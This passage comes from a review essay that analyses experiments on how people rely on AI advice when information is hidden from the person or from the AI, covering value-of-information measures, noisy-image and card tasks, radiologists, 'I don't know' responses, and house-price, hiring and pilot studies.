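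If the errors are negatively correlated, the AI tends to guess too high when the person guesses too low. The person can then always find a safe way to use the advice, provided they are sure that the AI is at least slightly informative. The same is true if the errors are uncorrelated. If the errors may be positively correlated, a safe rule for numerical estimates exists only when

γ < δ × *n*

Here γ is the largest covariance the person considers possible between their own errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest they consider possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, and *n* is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise. If δ is 0.4, γ has to be below 0.2 when half the variance in the person's estimates is noise, and below 0.04 when a tenth is. Hiding a useful feature from people makes their estimates noisier, so it can justify relying on an AI of unknown quality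 when doing so wasn't safe before. Hiding the feature from the AI as well may undo this by increasing the shared errors.

Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, models from 2025. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions about future events, probably in part because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong. It was 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried prompts designed to make the AI's errors differ from people's, but the correlation became negative only when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. Even then, combining human and AI forecasts reduced squared error by only about 6% compared with the best forecast from human estimates alone.

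The model still assumes that people know how good their own estimates are. Participants in a masking study may not know this, because they have probably never judged loans without seeing the borrower's income. A person who wrongly believes they are still right 80% of the time without it will keep their answers when they should switch, even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that there is no single Bayesian benchmark for people who do not know how the advice relates to the truth (the data-generating process, or DGP), because different assumptions about the AI lead to different rational responses. In their experiment, 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21, before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Kovach and colleagues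 told about half of the participants how the AI was trained and how accurate it was.

Under Bayes' rule, people who are unsure should change their beliefs most. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, someone who starts at 50% should move by 25 points, while someone at 5% who receives contrary advice should move by only 9. Participants' beliefs instead moved most when the advice contradicted a near-certain belief and less when they were unsure, whether or not they had the information about the AI. This makes masking studies harder to interpret, because hiding a feature leaves more people unsure. Their beliefs may then move less while their answers switch more often, since even a small move can take someone from 45% to over 50%. Researchers could measure both by asking for probabilities as well as answers.

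### The value of a piece of information

The value of a piece of information is how much seeing it improves the expected quality of a person's decision. In the worked example, a participant working alone is right 80% of the time with the income figure and 60% without it, so the figure is worth 20 points of accuracy. If the AI has the figure, the participant can reach 75% without seeing it by following the advice, so seeing it is worth only 5 points. If the AI doesn't have the figure, seeing it is worth 20 points again. The value of the advice also depends on what the person can see. Advice that is right 75% of the time adds nothing when the income figure is visible and 15 points when it is hidden.

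These figures assume that people make the best possible use of what they have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines the value of information in this way, as does the measure of added value that Guo and colleagues use to choose features. A value defined like this can never be negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore anything unhelpful. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, define it by what people actually do:

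VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*)

Here *x* is what the person can see of the case in both conditions. The term *r*₀ is the expected loss without the extra information, such as the share of decisions that are wrong, and *r*₁ is the expected loss with it. The value of the extra information can be negative. In one dataset that Giacchetta and colleagues used, people sorting real emails into legitimate and fraudulent were right about 79% of the time on their own and 76% when they also saw an AI's prediction.

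Giacchetta and colleagues treat disclosure as a causal intervention, like a treatment in a medical trial. The treatment acts on the decision-maker and leaves the case alone, since showing someone a borrower's income does not change whether the borrower repays. Nobody can make the same decision for the first time both with and without the income figure, so the researcher has to compare averages. The comparison gives the value of information under five assumptions:

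- Among cases that look the same without the extra information, those in which people see it are no easier or harder to judge than the others.
- Every kind of case occurs both with and without the information.
- The loss on record for each decision is the one that belongs to the condition the person was in.
- Each decision depends only on the information in that trial.
- The people in the two conditions come from the same population.

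Randomly assigning people and cases to conditions satisfies the first and last assumptions, and also the second if the researcher uses every case in both conditions. The fourth is the hardest to meet when each participant judges both masked and unmasked cases. For example, someone who has seen twenty incomes next to job titles can guess a masked income from the job title.

If the value of the information varies between cases, it makes sense to show it only where it helps. Giacchetta and colleagues trained a model to estimate this value for each case and disclosed the information where the estimate was highest, up to a fixed limit. They first tested this in simulations, where the hidden information was 11 of a case's 20 features and statistical models stood in for people. In the version with two possible answers, showing the hidden features in 30% of cases gave higher accuracy than showing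 them in all cases.

They then ran two user studies with 545 participants in total. These withheld only the AI's prediction, and participants could see the whole case throughout. The studies therefore measure the effect of advice, not how people respond when a feature is missing. Each participant classified either 20 emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or 20 noisy pictures into 16 categories. For pictures, the AI's prediction was a set of likely categories. Some participants chose when to request the prediction, up to 6 or 14 times. For the others, the trained model determined when they saw it.

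With pictures, participants were right 80% of the time when the model decided and 77% when they decided themselves, a significant difference. With emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, which did not differ significantly. On the emails that the model would have selected, participants who had requested the prediction gave the same answer as the AI 96% of the time, compared with 85% for those who received it automatically. If the automatic group had always adopted the AI's answer when they saw it, their accuracy would have been 85%.

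Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that people may value advice more when they have chosen to get it. But people presumably request advice on the emails they are least sure about, and being unsure is a good reason to follow it. The participants did not give an answer before seeing advice, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

### What participants must be told

In the worked example, a participant with income hidden should switch in every disagreement, but only someone who knows that the AI is more accurate than they are can work that out. A participant who doesn't know the AI's accuracy may reasonably guess that it is 55% and keep their own answer. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers cannot call such a person biased. To call participants biased, researchers must first give them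 enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best answer. They should then judge participants' decisions against that answer, not against how the case turned out.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, participants faced a task with a correct answer, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information, 3 of them in only some conditions. Four others did not report enough detail to tell.

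The missing information can be easy to overlook. Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which participants decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but they don't know how common delays are or whether the confidence figure takes account of which answer the AI gave, so even a perfect reasoner could not calculate the chance of a delay. Studies that did provide enough information rarely compared participants' performance with the best attainable. In some of these studies, the information did not match the cases that participants saw, most often because the researchers stated the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then used another set on which its accuracy was different. The same mismatch can easily arise in a masking study if the researcher states the full model's accuracy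 and then hides a feature from the model.

One objection is that people bring their own knowledge of flights or loans to the task, so they need less explanation. Hullman and colleagues reply that the researcher is then also testing whether participants' prior beliefs match the dataset. They recommend collecting each person's own answer first and treating the decision as a choice between that answer and the AI's, as the worked example does. If a researcher tells participants too little, the study can't show that they switched too often, though it can still show that hiding income raised the switch rate if the researcher assigned the conditions at random.

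Applied to a masking study, the argument means that participants need to know:

- which answers they can give and what each correct or incorrect answer earns, with the researcher using the same rule to score them;
- how common each outcome is among the cases they will judge;
- how often the AI is right on those cases in their condition, separately for each of its answers if the rates differ;
- which facts the AI has, so that they can tell where it is likely to go wrong;
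- how the researcher chose which values to hide;
- how often people are right without the hidden feature.

Practice cases with the correct answers can give participants a rough idea of their own accuracy and the AI's, without the researcher stating either. For example, participants could judge 20 loans without the income figure and see after each one whether they and the AI were right. The researcher should then base the benchmark on what a rational person could learn from those 20 loans, which is much less certain than the true rates. An AI that is right 75% of the time will get 12 or fewer of the 20 right in about one set in ten.

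## Hiding information from the person

If a person can't see a useful fact that the AI has, the person becomes less accurate and should follow the AI's advice more often, as the benchmark calculation showed. Testing whether people do this requires giving the AI the fact throughout and comparing people who can see it with people who can't. None of the experiments in this section makes exactly that comparison. In some, the AI doesn't have the information either. In others, people see the whole case but don't know enough to judge it. Two experiments mentioned earlier don't make the comparison either. In Guo and colleagues' house-pricing experiment, participants could never read the two features that only the AI could use, and the first phase of Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment hid the personality rating from the AI as well.

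### Noisy pictures

Adding noise to a picture lets a researcher control how much of it people can make out. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 online workers to sort 256 pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, boat and oven. The pictures had eight levels of noise, from none to severe, with 32 pictures at each level.

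Each participant worked with one of three AIs, which was either less accurate than people on these pictures, about as accurate, or more accurate. On 192 trials, the AI's advice appeared next to the picture from the start, as a grid of the 16 categories in which a darker green meant more confidence. On the other 64 trials, participants worked alone. On every trial, they rated their confidence in their answer as low, medium or high, and then saw the correct answer.

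Participants were more accurate with advice from any of the three AIs than without it, and the more accurate AIs helped more. (The paper shows accuracy in graphs and gives no exact percentages.) With the weakest AI, participants were also more accurate than the AI alone, so this group achieved complementary performance. With the other two, participants were about as accurate as the AI, which makes it harder to tell whether they were choosing when to follow it.

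Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared these results with a ceiling that counts a picture as correct if either the unaided person or the AI got it right. Participants came close to this demanding ceiling with all three AIs. In the loan example with income hidden only from the participant, the same ceiling would be 90%, but the best switch rate gives an accuracy of only 75%. One possible reason for the difference is that people can check advice about a picture. Someone who reads "elephant" next to a noisy picture can look again and find the trunk, but a prediction that a borrower will default doesn't reveal the borrower's income. People may therefore use advice less well when a fact is missing than when a picture is noisy.

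Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three other reasons: people know how good they are at recognising everyday objects, rating their confidence made them think about each answer, and the feedback taught them when the AI was reliable. The experiment did not vary any of these, so it can't show which mattered.

It also can't show whether noise made people rely on the AI more. Participants gave no first answer on the trials with advice, so the study has no switch rate to compare across noise levels, although later models try to estimate it. The AI also judged the same noisy picture as the person, so a well-informed person should follow it more as noise increases only if the noise harms their own accuracy more than the AI's. On pictures where participants reported low confidence, the AI was also inaccurate, and participants did far better than they would have by always accepting its answer. But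 they reported their confidence after seeing the advice, so low confidence may partly reflect advice that looked doubtful.

### Part of a pile of cards

In a card game, researchers can calculate exactly what the hidden information is worth. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 703 people to guess the colour of a card drawn at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 of the cards, stated their confidence that the drawn card was red, and guessed a colour. They then saw the AI's confidence in red and could revise both answers. Each correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and each wrong one lost a point. Players saw the drawn card after each of the 24 rounds.

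The AI's confidence matched the share of red cards on average. When it was 62%, for example, the piles averaged 62% red, but individual piles had somewhat more or fewer red cards. A player who always chose the colour the AI favoured would have been right 73% of the time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez liken the AI's information to seeing 13 cards, so a player who saw a fair sample of 21 had more information than the AI.

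The sample wasn't always fair. Three groups of about 100 players saw different selections from the same kinds of pile:

- One group saw a random selection.
- Another saw a selection that exaggerated the truth, with extra red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence implied and extra black cards when it was less red.
- The third saw a misleading selection, with extra black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence implied and extra red cards when it was less red.

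Suppose a pile has 45 red cards and 20 black ones, and the AI's confidence in red is below the true 69%. In the misleading group, a player would see about 9 red cards and 12 black ones on average, and would probably guess black.

In every group, players' first confidence ratings centred on the share of red cards they could see. They seem to have assumed the visible cards were representative of the whole pile, much as Gehlbach and colleagues found that people assume they have enough information. The visible cards gave no sign that the selection was biased, and the one card drawn each round was only weak evidence of it.

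Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured the effect of advice by checking whether the final guess matched the pile's majority colour. When the first guess was the minority colour, players in the random and exaggerated groups ended up with the majority colour at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the misleading group. Their switch rate was not necessarily 15 points higher, because the measure also counts rounds in which the AI favoured the same wrong colour as the player. The AI and the player disagreed less often in the misleading group, so the AI had fewer chances to correct players there.

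Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez explain the difference by how well the AI's confidence fits together with the player's, which they call alignment. If both become more confident in red, red should become more likely. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation of this rule:

max [P(red | *a*, *h*) − P(red | *a*′, *h*′)], over all pairs with *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′

Here *a* and *a*′ are levels of the AI's confidence in red, and *h* and *h*′ are levels of the player's. The error was 0.06 in the random group, 0.10 in the exaggerated group and 0.20 in the misleading group. In the misleading group, when two piles had the same AI confidence, the pile with fewer red cards could have more of them visible.

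This misalignment limits how accurate a player can be by guessing red more readily as either confidence rises. The limit was almost the same in all groups, but players' final accuracy differed more, so most of the loss in the misleading group came from how players used the two pieces of information.

A fourth group of 100 players saw the same misleading selections with an adjusted AI. Using data from 302 other players, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recalculated the AI's confidence separately for players who started with very low, low, high or very high confidence in red. This reduced the alignment error to 0.12. Players who started with the wrong colour corrected it about 2 points more often, though the evidence for this was weak. Those who started with the right colour kept it about 2 points more often, and the evidence for this was much stronger.

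Players who believed that their 21 cards were a random sample had good reason to rely on them, but anyone who knew about the misleading selection should have relied on the AI more. Every player saw the same number of cards, so the experiment shows what happens when the visible cards misrepresent the full set. Showing some players 5 cards and others 40 would test how people respond to having less information, and the researcher could calculate the best response for each number of cards.

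### Radiologists without the patient's history

The two-by-two radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues comes closest to hiding one fact from experts in a realistic task. The researchers showed or hid the clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The 227 radiologists knew that the AI, an academic model from 2019, used only the X-ray.

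For each patient, radiologists used a slider to give the probability that a condition was present. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the judgments of five chest specialists, rounded the result to "present" or "absent", and compared the radiologists' answers with this standard. Across all conditions, the radiologists' decisions about whether to treat or follow up matched the standard 73% of the time.

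The estimates in the August 2026 version of the paper give these averages, in percentage points:

| What the radiologist saw | Distance from the AI's probability | Distance from the specialists' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| X-ray and history | 21.1 | 21.7 |
| X-ray and AI | 17.2 | 22.9 |
| X-ray, history and AI | 17.3 | 22.1 |

Radiologists moved 4.0 points towards the AI when the history was hidden and 3.8 points when it was visible. One would expect a well-informed person to move further when the history was hidden, but this difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of hiding the history runs from −0.4 to +0.8 points, which rules out a large effect.

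This is weak evidence that people fail to respond to missing information, because the history helped so little. Hiding it moved the radiologists' assessments only 0.9 points further from the specialists' verdict, so the best way to use the AI would hardly have changed.

Even that small benefit depends on how the researchers define the right answer. The five specialists had seen the history, so radiologists who also saw it may have agreed with them more for that reason alone. Agarwal and colleagues also tried standards based on other participants' answers. Showing radiologists the history brought them 1.4 points closer to the standard set by participants who had seen it, but no closer to the one set by participants who had seen only the X-ray. A researcher who hides a fact should therefore try to score answers against an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of that fact, such as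 whether a loan was repaid, although many chest conditions have no test that would provide one.

The radiologists made larger errors in how they used the AI in general. The AI ranked patients by risk more accurately than 78% of them did, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. In the model that best fits their behaviour, they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own evidence nearly nine-tenths, and they showed the correlation neglect described earlier. When the AI put the probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would on average have lowered them.

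These errors partly cancelled out the benefits. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' answers when the radiologists were unsure without AI, but worsened them when the radiologists were confident that the patient did not have the condition. A mask that left many more radiologists unsure might therefore make the same AI more useful, but hiding the history was too mild a mask to test this.

Self-confidence may explain the low weight on the AI's evidence better than distrust does. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overestimated their own information than because they underestimated the AI. People who overestimate their own information could easily fail to notice how much accuracy they lose when a researcher hides some of it.

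### When the AI knows more than its user

A person can also see every detail of a case but be unable to judge it. *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) uses "knowledge imbalance" for situations where the AI alone is much more accurate than the user alone. The researchers asked lay people to name birds in photographs with an AI's help. They chose mostly uncommon species and avoided descriptive names such as "red-winged blackbird", which would have let participants check the AI's suggestion against the picture.

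In one version of the task, participants looked at the photograph and could then ask the AI for its suggestion. In other versions, they contributed to the prediction, for example by describing features they could see for the AI to use. The more involved participants were more willing to agree with the AI, and they viewed it and the collaboration more positively.

Participants who know that the AI is much better than they are at naming birds should accept nearly all of its suggestions, so more agreement usually means better decisions in this task. But describing a wing didn't teach participants any bird names, so involvement may have made the suggestions more appealing without making people better at spotting mistakes. Involvement can also create correlated errors. If a participant describes a brown wing as grey, the AI works from the same error, and a suggestion that fits the description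 will look more convincing than it should.

The benchmark calculation treats a missing fact and missing knowledge alike, since both lower unaided accuracy, but people may experience them differently. A participant who sees a blank income line knows what is missing and can think about how it might matter, while someone who doesn't know the names of birds sees the whole photograph and has no specific missing detail to consider. So a result about lay users doesn't show how they would respond to a masked feature.

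### Do people say that they cannot tell?

Someone who is missing an important fact might reasonably decline to answer, but the experiments above give little chance to see this. Participants had to choose a category for every noisy picture and a colour for every card, although they could report low confidence. Radiologists could report a probability near 50%, but that is not quite the same as saying they needed the history.

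*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this effect directly, without hiding any information. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some participants had access to answers from an AI called Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions. They chose whether to ask for its answer in Studies 1 to 3, and it appeared automatically in Study 4. In the paid conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer.

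| Study | Participants | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
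| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. It also made people more confident. In Study 2, without payment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the AI and 76 with it. People with access gave fewer correct answers overall, so some of them must have adopted a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

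Payment made people more cautious about the AI. In Study 3, they asked for its answer on 4.5 of the six questions when paid for accuracy and 5.3 when not. But paid people with the AI still answered far too often, even though they could decline a question without losing money. They got 16% of questions right and about 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for those without the AI.

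Whether participants made a mistake depends on what they knew. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know how accurate the AI was on these questions, and they might reasonably have expected it to know about films. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the questions correctly when Marcoccia and colleagues tested them, though all three failed on the hardest one. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the experiments show that people gave an available answer instead of saying "I don't know", and that following it left them worse off here, but not that they reasoned badly from the information they had. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" responses by as much.

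The participants in these studies lacked knowledge, but the researchers hid no part of a question from them. People may find it easier to say "I can't tell" when a screen marks an applicant's income as missing, because they have an obvious excuse. Or they may find it harder, if the applicant's other ten features make the case look complete. Testing this would require a masking study that lets people decline to answer.

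Such a study should let participants decline to answer both before and after they see the AI's advice. If participants who have no idea must choose between "repay" and "default", their first answer is a guess that they will readily give up, which will raise the switch rate. Asking for confidence may cause a related problem. Study 2 was the only study that asked for confidence ratings, and fewer people declined without the AI than in the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing.

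The payment must also make declining worthwhile. With equal rewards and penalties, a person should answer whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong, so they would never gain by declining a yes/no question. If a wrong answer costs three times as much as a correct one earns, they should answer only when they are at least 75% sure. In the loan example with income hidden only from the participant, someone who is right 60% of the time should then decline every case when working alone. With advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time and makes independent errors, they should answer when the AI agrees with them, because the shared answer is right 82% of the time. They should decline when it disagrees, because the AI's answer, though more likely to be right than theirs, is right only 67% of the time. For a participant who reasons perfectly, advice would therefore lower the share of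 declined cases from 100% to 45%. Only a larger fall would suggest that the AI's answers make people too willing to answer.

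## Hiding information from the AI

People often know things that an AI doesn't. A loan officer may have met the applicant, and a doctor may have talked to the patient. To study how people use this private information, researchers hide a fact from the AI but show it to the person. In the loan example, an AI without the income figure is right 60% of the time, and a participant who can see it is right 80% of the time. The participant should therefore keep their own answer whenever the two disagree.

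To make a good decision when the AI lacks a fact, participants have to use the fact well in their own judgment and remember that the AI's advice doesn't account for it. Experiments provide good evidence that people use a fact when it is on the screen, but much less evidence on whether they discount the advice because the AI lacks that fact.

### When the AI loses very little

In the 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, half of the 72 participants predicted incomes with a model trained on all eight attributes, and half used one trained without marital status. Everyone could see marital status. Participants with the incomplete model read that it did not consider this attribute, and the row on their screen was labeled "extra information for you". The missing attribute had no detectable effect on how often participants adopted the AI's answer (p = .792, meaning that if there were no true effect,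 about 79% of such experiments would show a difference at least this large). Zhang and colleagues concluded that participants did not distrust the incomplete model, and that this was rational because the two models were almost equally accurate.

The result is weak evidence that people ignore what an AI lacks, partly because the study was small. Zhang and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's prediction and whether they saw its confidence, which made eight combinations with nine people in each. Comparing the two models pools these into two groups of 36. But half of each group never saw a prediction and could only hand cases over to the AI, so only 18 people in each group had a true switch rate.

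If switch rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an experiment with 36 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 points. For the same chance, the difference has to be about 24 points with 18 people per group and about 35 with nine. If learning about the gap had made people switch 10 points less often, this study would probably have missed it.

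The study had another problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Removing marital status lowered the AI's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%. On the harder cases that participants saw, the AI was right 75% of the time and participants 65%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right in 61.8% of disagreements, and losing one percentage point of accuracy would lower this to 60.5%. Even participants who fully understood that the AI lacked marital status would therefore have had almost no reason to treat its advice differently.

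Participants may not have gained much from marital status either. Beside each attribute, the screen showed how many people in ten with that value earned more than $50,000. In the paper's example profile, the figure for marital status was 4, the same as for age and lower than for occupation, so the screen gave no sign that marital status was the model's most important feature. Participants were also less accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence, and cases that were hard for the AI tended to be hard for them too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra attribute may not have given people enough of an advantage to correct the AI's mistakes.

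A researcher can check for such an advantage before running the main study. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a statistical test of whether people's predictions are still related to the outcome after accounting for the model's features. If they are, people may know something that the model doesn't. If unaided answers in a trial run show no such relation, participants probably have little to add to the AI's advice, and an unchanged switch rate in the main study would mean very little.

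### When people gain a useful fact

In the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI predicted prices from the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but not from the photograph of the house. After exclusions, the analysis covered 48 participants who saw the photograph and 53 who did not. The instructions stressed that the AI had no access to the photographs, according to an earlier account of the experiment, *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022). For each of 15 houses, participants estimated the price, saw the AI's prediction with a range showing its uncertainty, and then adjusted that prediction to reach a final price.

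| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Participant with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 |

Participants who saw the photograph achieved complementary performance, because their final prices were significantly more accurate than both their first estimates and the AI's predictions. Without the photograph, participants' final prices were slightly more accurate than the AI's predictions, but the difference was not significant.

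The photograph reduced the error of people's first estimates by about $51,000 but the error of their final prices by only about $12,000. It helped less with the final prices because the AI's advice had already removed much of the error that the photograph would otherwise have corrected, so the difference doesn't mean that people wasted three-quarters of the photograph's value.

Hemmer and colleagues measured how well participants combined their own estimates with the AI's by looking at houses where the participant's first estimate was closer to the true price than the AI's. The available gain on such a house is the AI's error minus the error of the participant's first estimate. The realised gain is the AI's error minus the error of the participant's final estimate, limited to between zero and the available gain.

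Suppose the true price is $700,000, the AI predicts $800,000, and the participant's first estimate is $740,000. The available gain is $60,000. If the participant settles on $780,000, the realised gain is $20,000, or a third of what was available. Averaged over all houses, with zero for those where the AI was at least as close, the results were:

| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
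| Available gain | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Realised gain | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Share realised | 34% | 45% |
| Net loss from all other changes | $11,483 | $12,789 |
| Improvement on the AI alone | $2,985 | $15,071 |

People who saw the photograph therefore had more opportunities to correct the AI and used a larger share of them. But a high share doesn't necessarily mean that people relied on the AI well. A participant who ignored the AI altogether would score 100%, because they would keep their own estimate on every house where it was closer. They would also keep it whenever the AI was closer. In the group with photographs, ignoring the AI would have produced the full gain of $61,970 and a loss of $99,400, leaving people $37,430 worse off than if they had accepted the AI's prediction.

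The share therefore needs to be read together with the losses. The net loss was only slightly, and not significantly, larger with the photograph than without it. Participants who saw the photograph seem to have corrected more of the AI's errors without making many more of its good predictions worse.

The study doesn't directly measure how much weight people put on the advice. Someone who always gave the AI's estimate the same weight, a habit called naive advice weighting, would also reach better final prices after seeing the photograph, because their own first estimates would be better. Asking people to adjust the AI's number, instead of revising their own, may also have kept final prices close to the AI's. Hemmer and colleagues recruited 60 people per group, then removed 12 from the group with photographs and 7 from the other for entering impossible prices or being statistical outliers.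 If the removed participants were mostly poor estimators, the uneven exclusions may have made the photograph look slightly more useful than it was.

The hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues was much larger, with 752 participants who each judged 40 job candidates. For the first 20 candidates, participants saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer might learn by meeting the candidate. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never received the personality rating.

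A formula determined the right candidates to hire, weighting education by 1, experience by 1.2 and personality by 1.5. Participants and the AI had to work out the pattern from the same ten past decisions. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the personality rating and less accurate than people who had it. Under the simple benchmark, participants should therefore have switched to the AI's choice every time they disagreed with it in the first phase and never in the second.

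One group saw only the AI's recommendation. The others also saw either brief reasoning for it (one argument) or extensive reasoning (three arguments).

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the rating | Agreement with the rating | Gain in accuracy between phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

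In all three groups, participants became much more accurate and agreed with the AI less often once they had the rating. A gain of 18.2 points means three to four more correct decisions out of 20. Showing the AI's reasoning reduced the gain by 2 to 3 points, or about half a decision in 20. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning "crowds out" people's own knowledge. The effect is statistically significant but small compared with the benefit of the rating.

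Some of this difference also comes from the first phase, when the AI was more accurate than the participants and reading its reasoning made them slightly more accurate by persuading them to follow the AI's advice. Participants who saw reasoning therefore started the second phase from a higher level and had less to gain. The 3.2-point gap between no reasoning and extensive reasoning combines this early benefit with the later harm, so it overstates how much accuracy people lost by reading the reasoning when they had private information.

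The fall in agreement is harder to interpret than the rise in accuracy, because people who can see the personality rating will reach the AI's answer less often on their own. Suppose that in the group without reasoning, first answers matched the AI's in 80% of cases without the rating and 60% with it, and that participants switched to the AI's answer in 43.5% of disagreements in both phases. Agreement would then fall from 88.7% to 77.4%, almost exactly as observed, without any fall in reliance or trust.

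The formula for the correct answers lets us estimate roughly how much agreement to expect. Suppose that all combinations of ratings are equally common and that every candidate with an above-average score is worth hiring. A person who applied all three weights correctly would then agree in about 75% of cases with an AI that correctly applied only the weights for education and experience. The observed agreement of 77.3% is close to this. But real participants had only ten examples to learn from and would have made mistakes, so they may still have agreed with some wrong advice.

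### The fixed order of the hiring experiment

Because everyone got the personality rating in the second phase, the gain of 18.2 points may include the effect of practice. Before that phase, participants studied the same ten past cases again with the personality ratings filled in, so anyone who had misunderstood the task had another chance to learn it. Chen and colleagues gave no feedback on answers, which limited how much people could learn, but people can improve with practice even without feedback. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect and made the rating look less useful.

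The retraining also drew attention to the personality rating, as intended. The ten cases in the first phase included two candidates with identical ratings for education and experience, but the employer had hired one and rejected the other. Participants could not explain this from what they saw, so when the personality ratings appeared, they may have realised how much the new information mattered. The experiment therefore shows what people do with private information after a researcher has taught them to use it and told them that the AI lacks it. People who just happen to know something extra may make less use of it.

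An additional group could have separated these effects by going through both phases and studying the ten cases twice without ever seeing the personality rating. Any improvement in this group would have come from practice and retraining, so the researcher could have subtracted it from the other groups' gains. A further group could have seen the rating without being told that the AI lacked it.

Random assignment to the three kinds of reasoning keeps practice effects from biasing the comparison between groups only if those effects are the same for everyone. Participants who saw reasoning spent the first phase reading arguments about education and experience, which may have taught them to judge candidates by those two ratings. Their smaller gain in the second phase could then come from what they learned in the first, rather than from the reasoning on the screen at the time. Comparing groups that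 had the rating from the start would test this.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the AI's original reasoning before participants read it, with instructions to give three reasons that supported the final decision. For the brief version, the instructions ruled out any conclusion that sounded undecided. The original reasoning of such models often includes doubts and reversals, which might have warned participants about weak recommendations. The experiment is thus better evidence about the effect of a one-sided case for the AI's answer than about the effect of revealing how the AI reached it.

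### When people have to think of the missing fact

In the house-price and hiring experiments, the extra fact was on the screen, but in real decisions people may have to remember it, ask for it or realise that it matters. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Beyond Recommendations*, with 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. In one scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land there. They had to choose another airport using a tablet that compared runways, weather, fuel and flying time.

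The software favoured Hanover, the usual alternative. But the other flights to Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up. The software did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in its table. Pilots could ask air traffic control about the traffic.

Eight pilots used each version of the software. One version only displayed the information, and the others also gave recommendations, showed coloured hints about possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, or did both. Zhang, Feger and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. They also recorded why the other pilots avoided Hanover.

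| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
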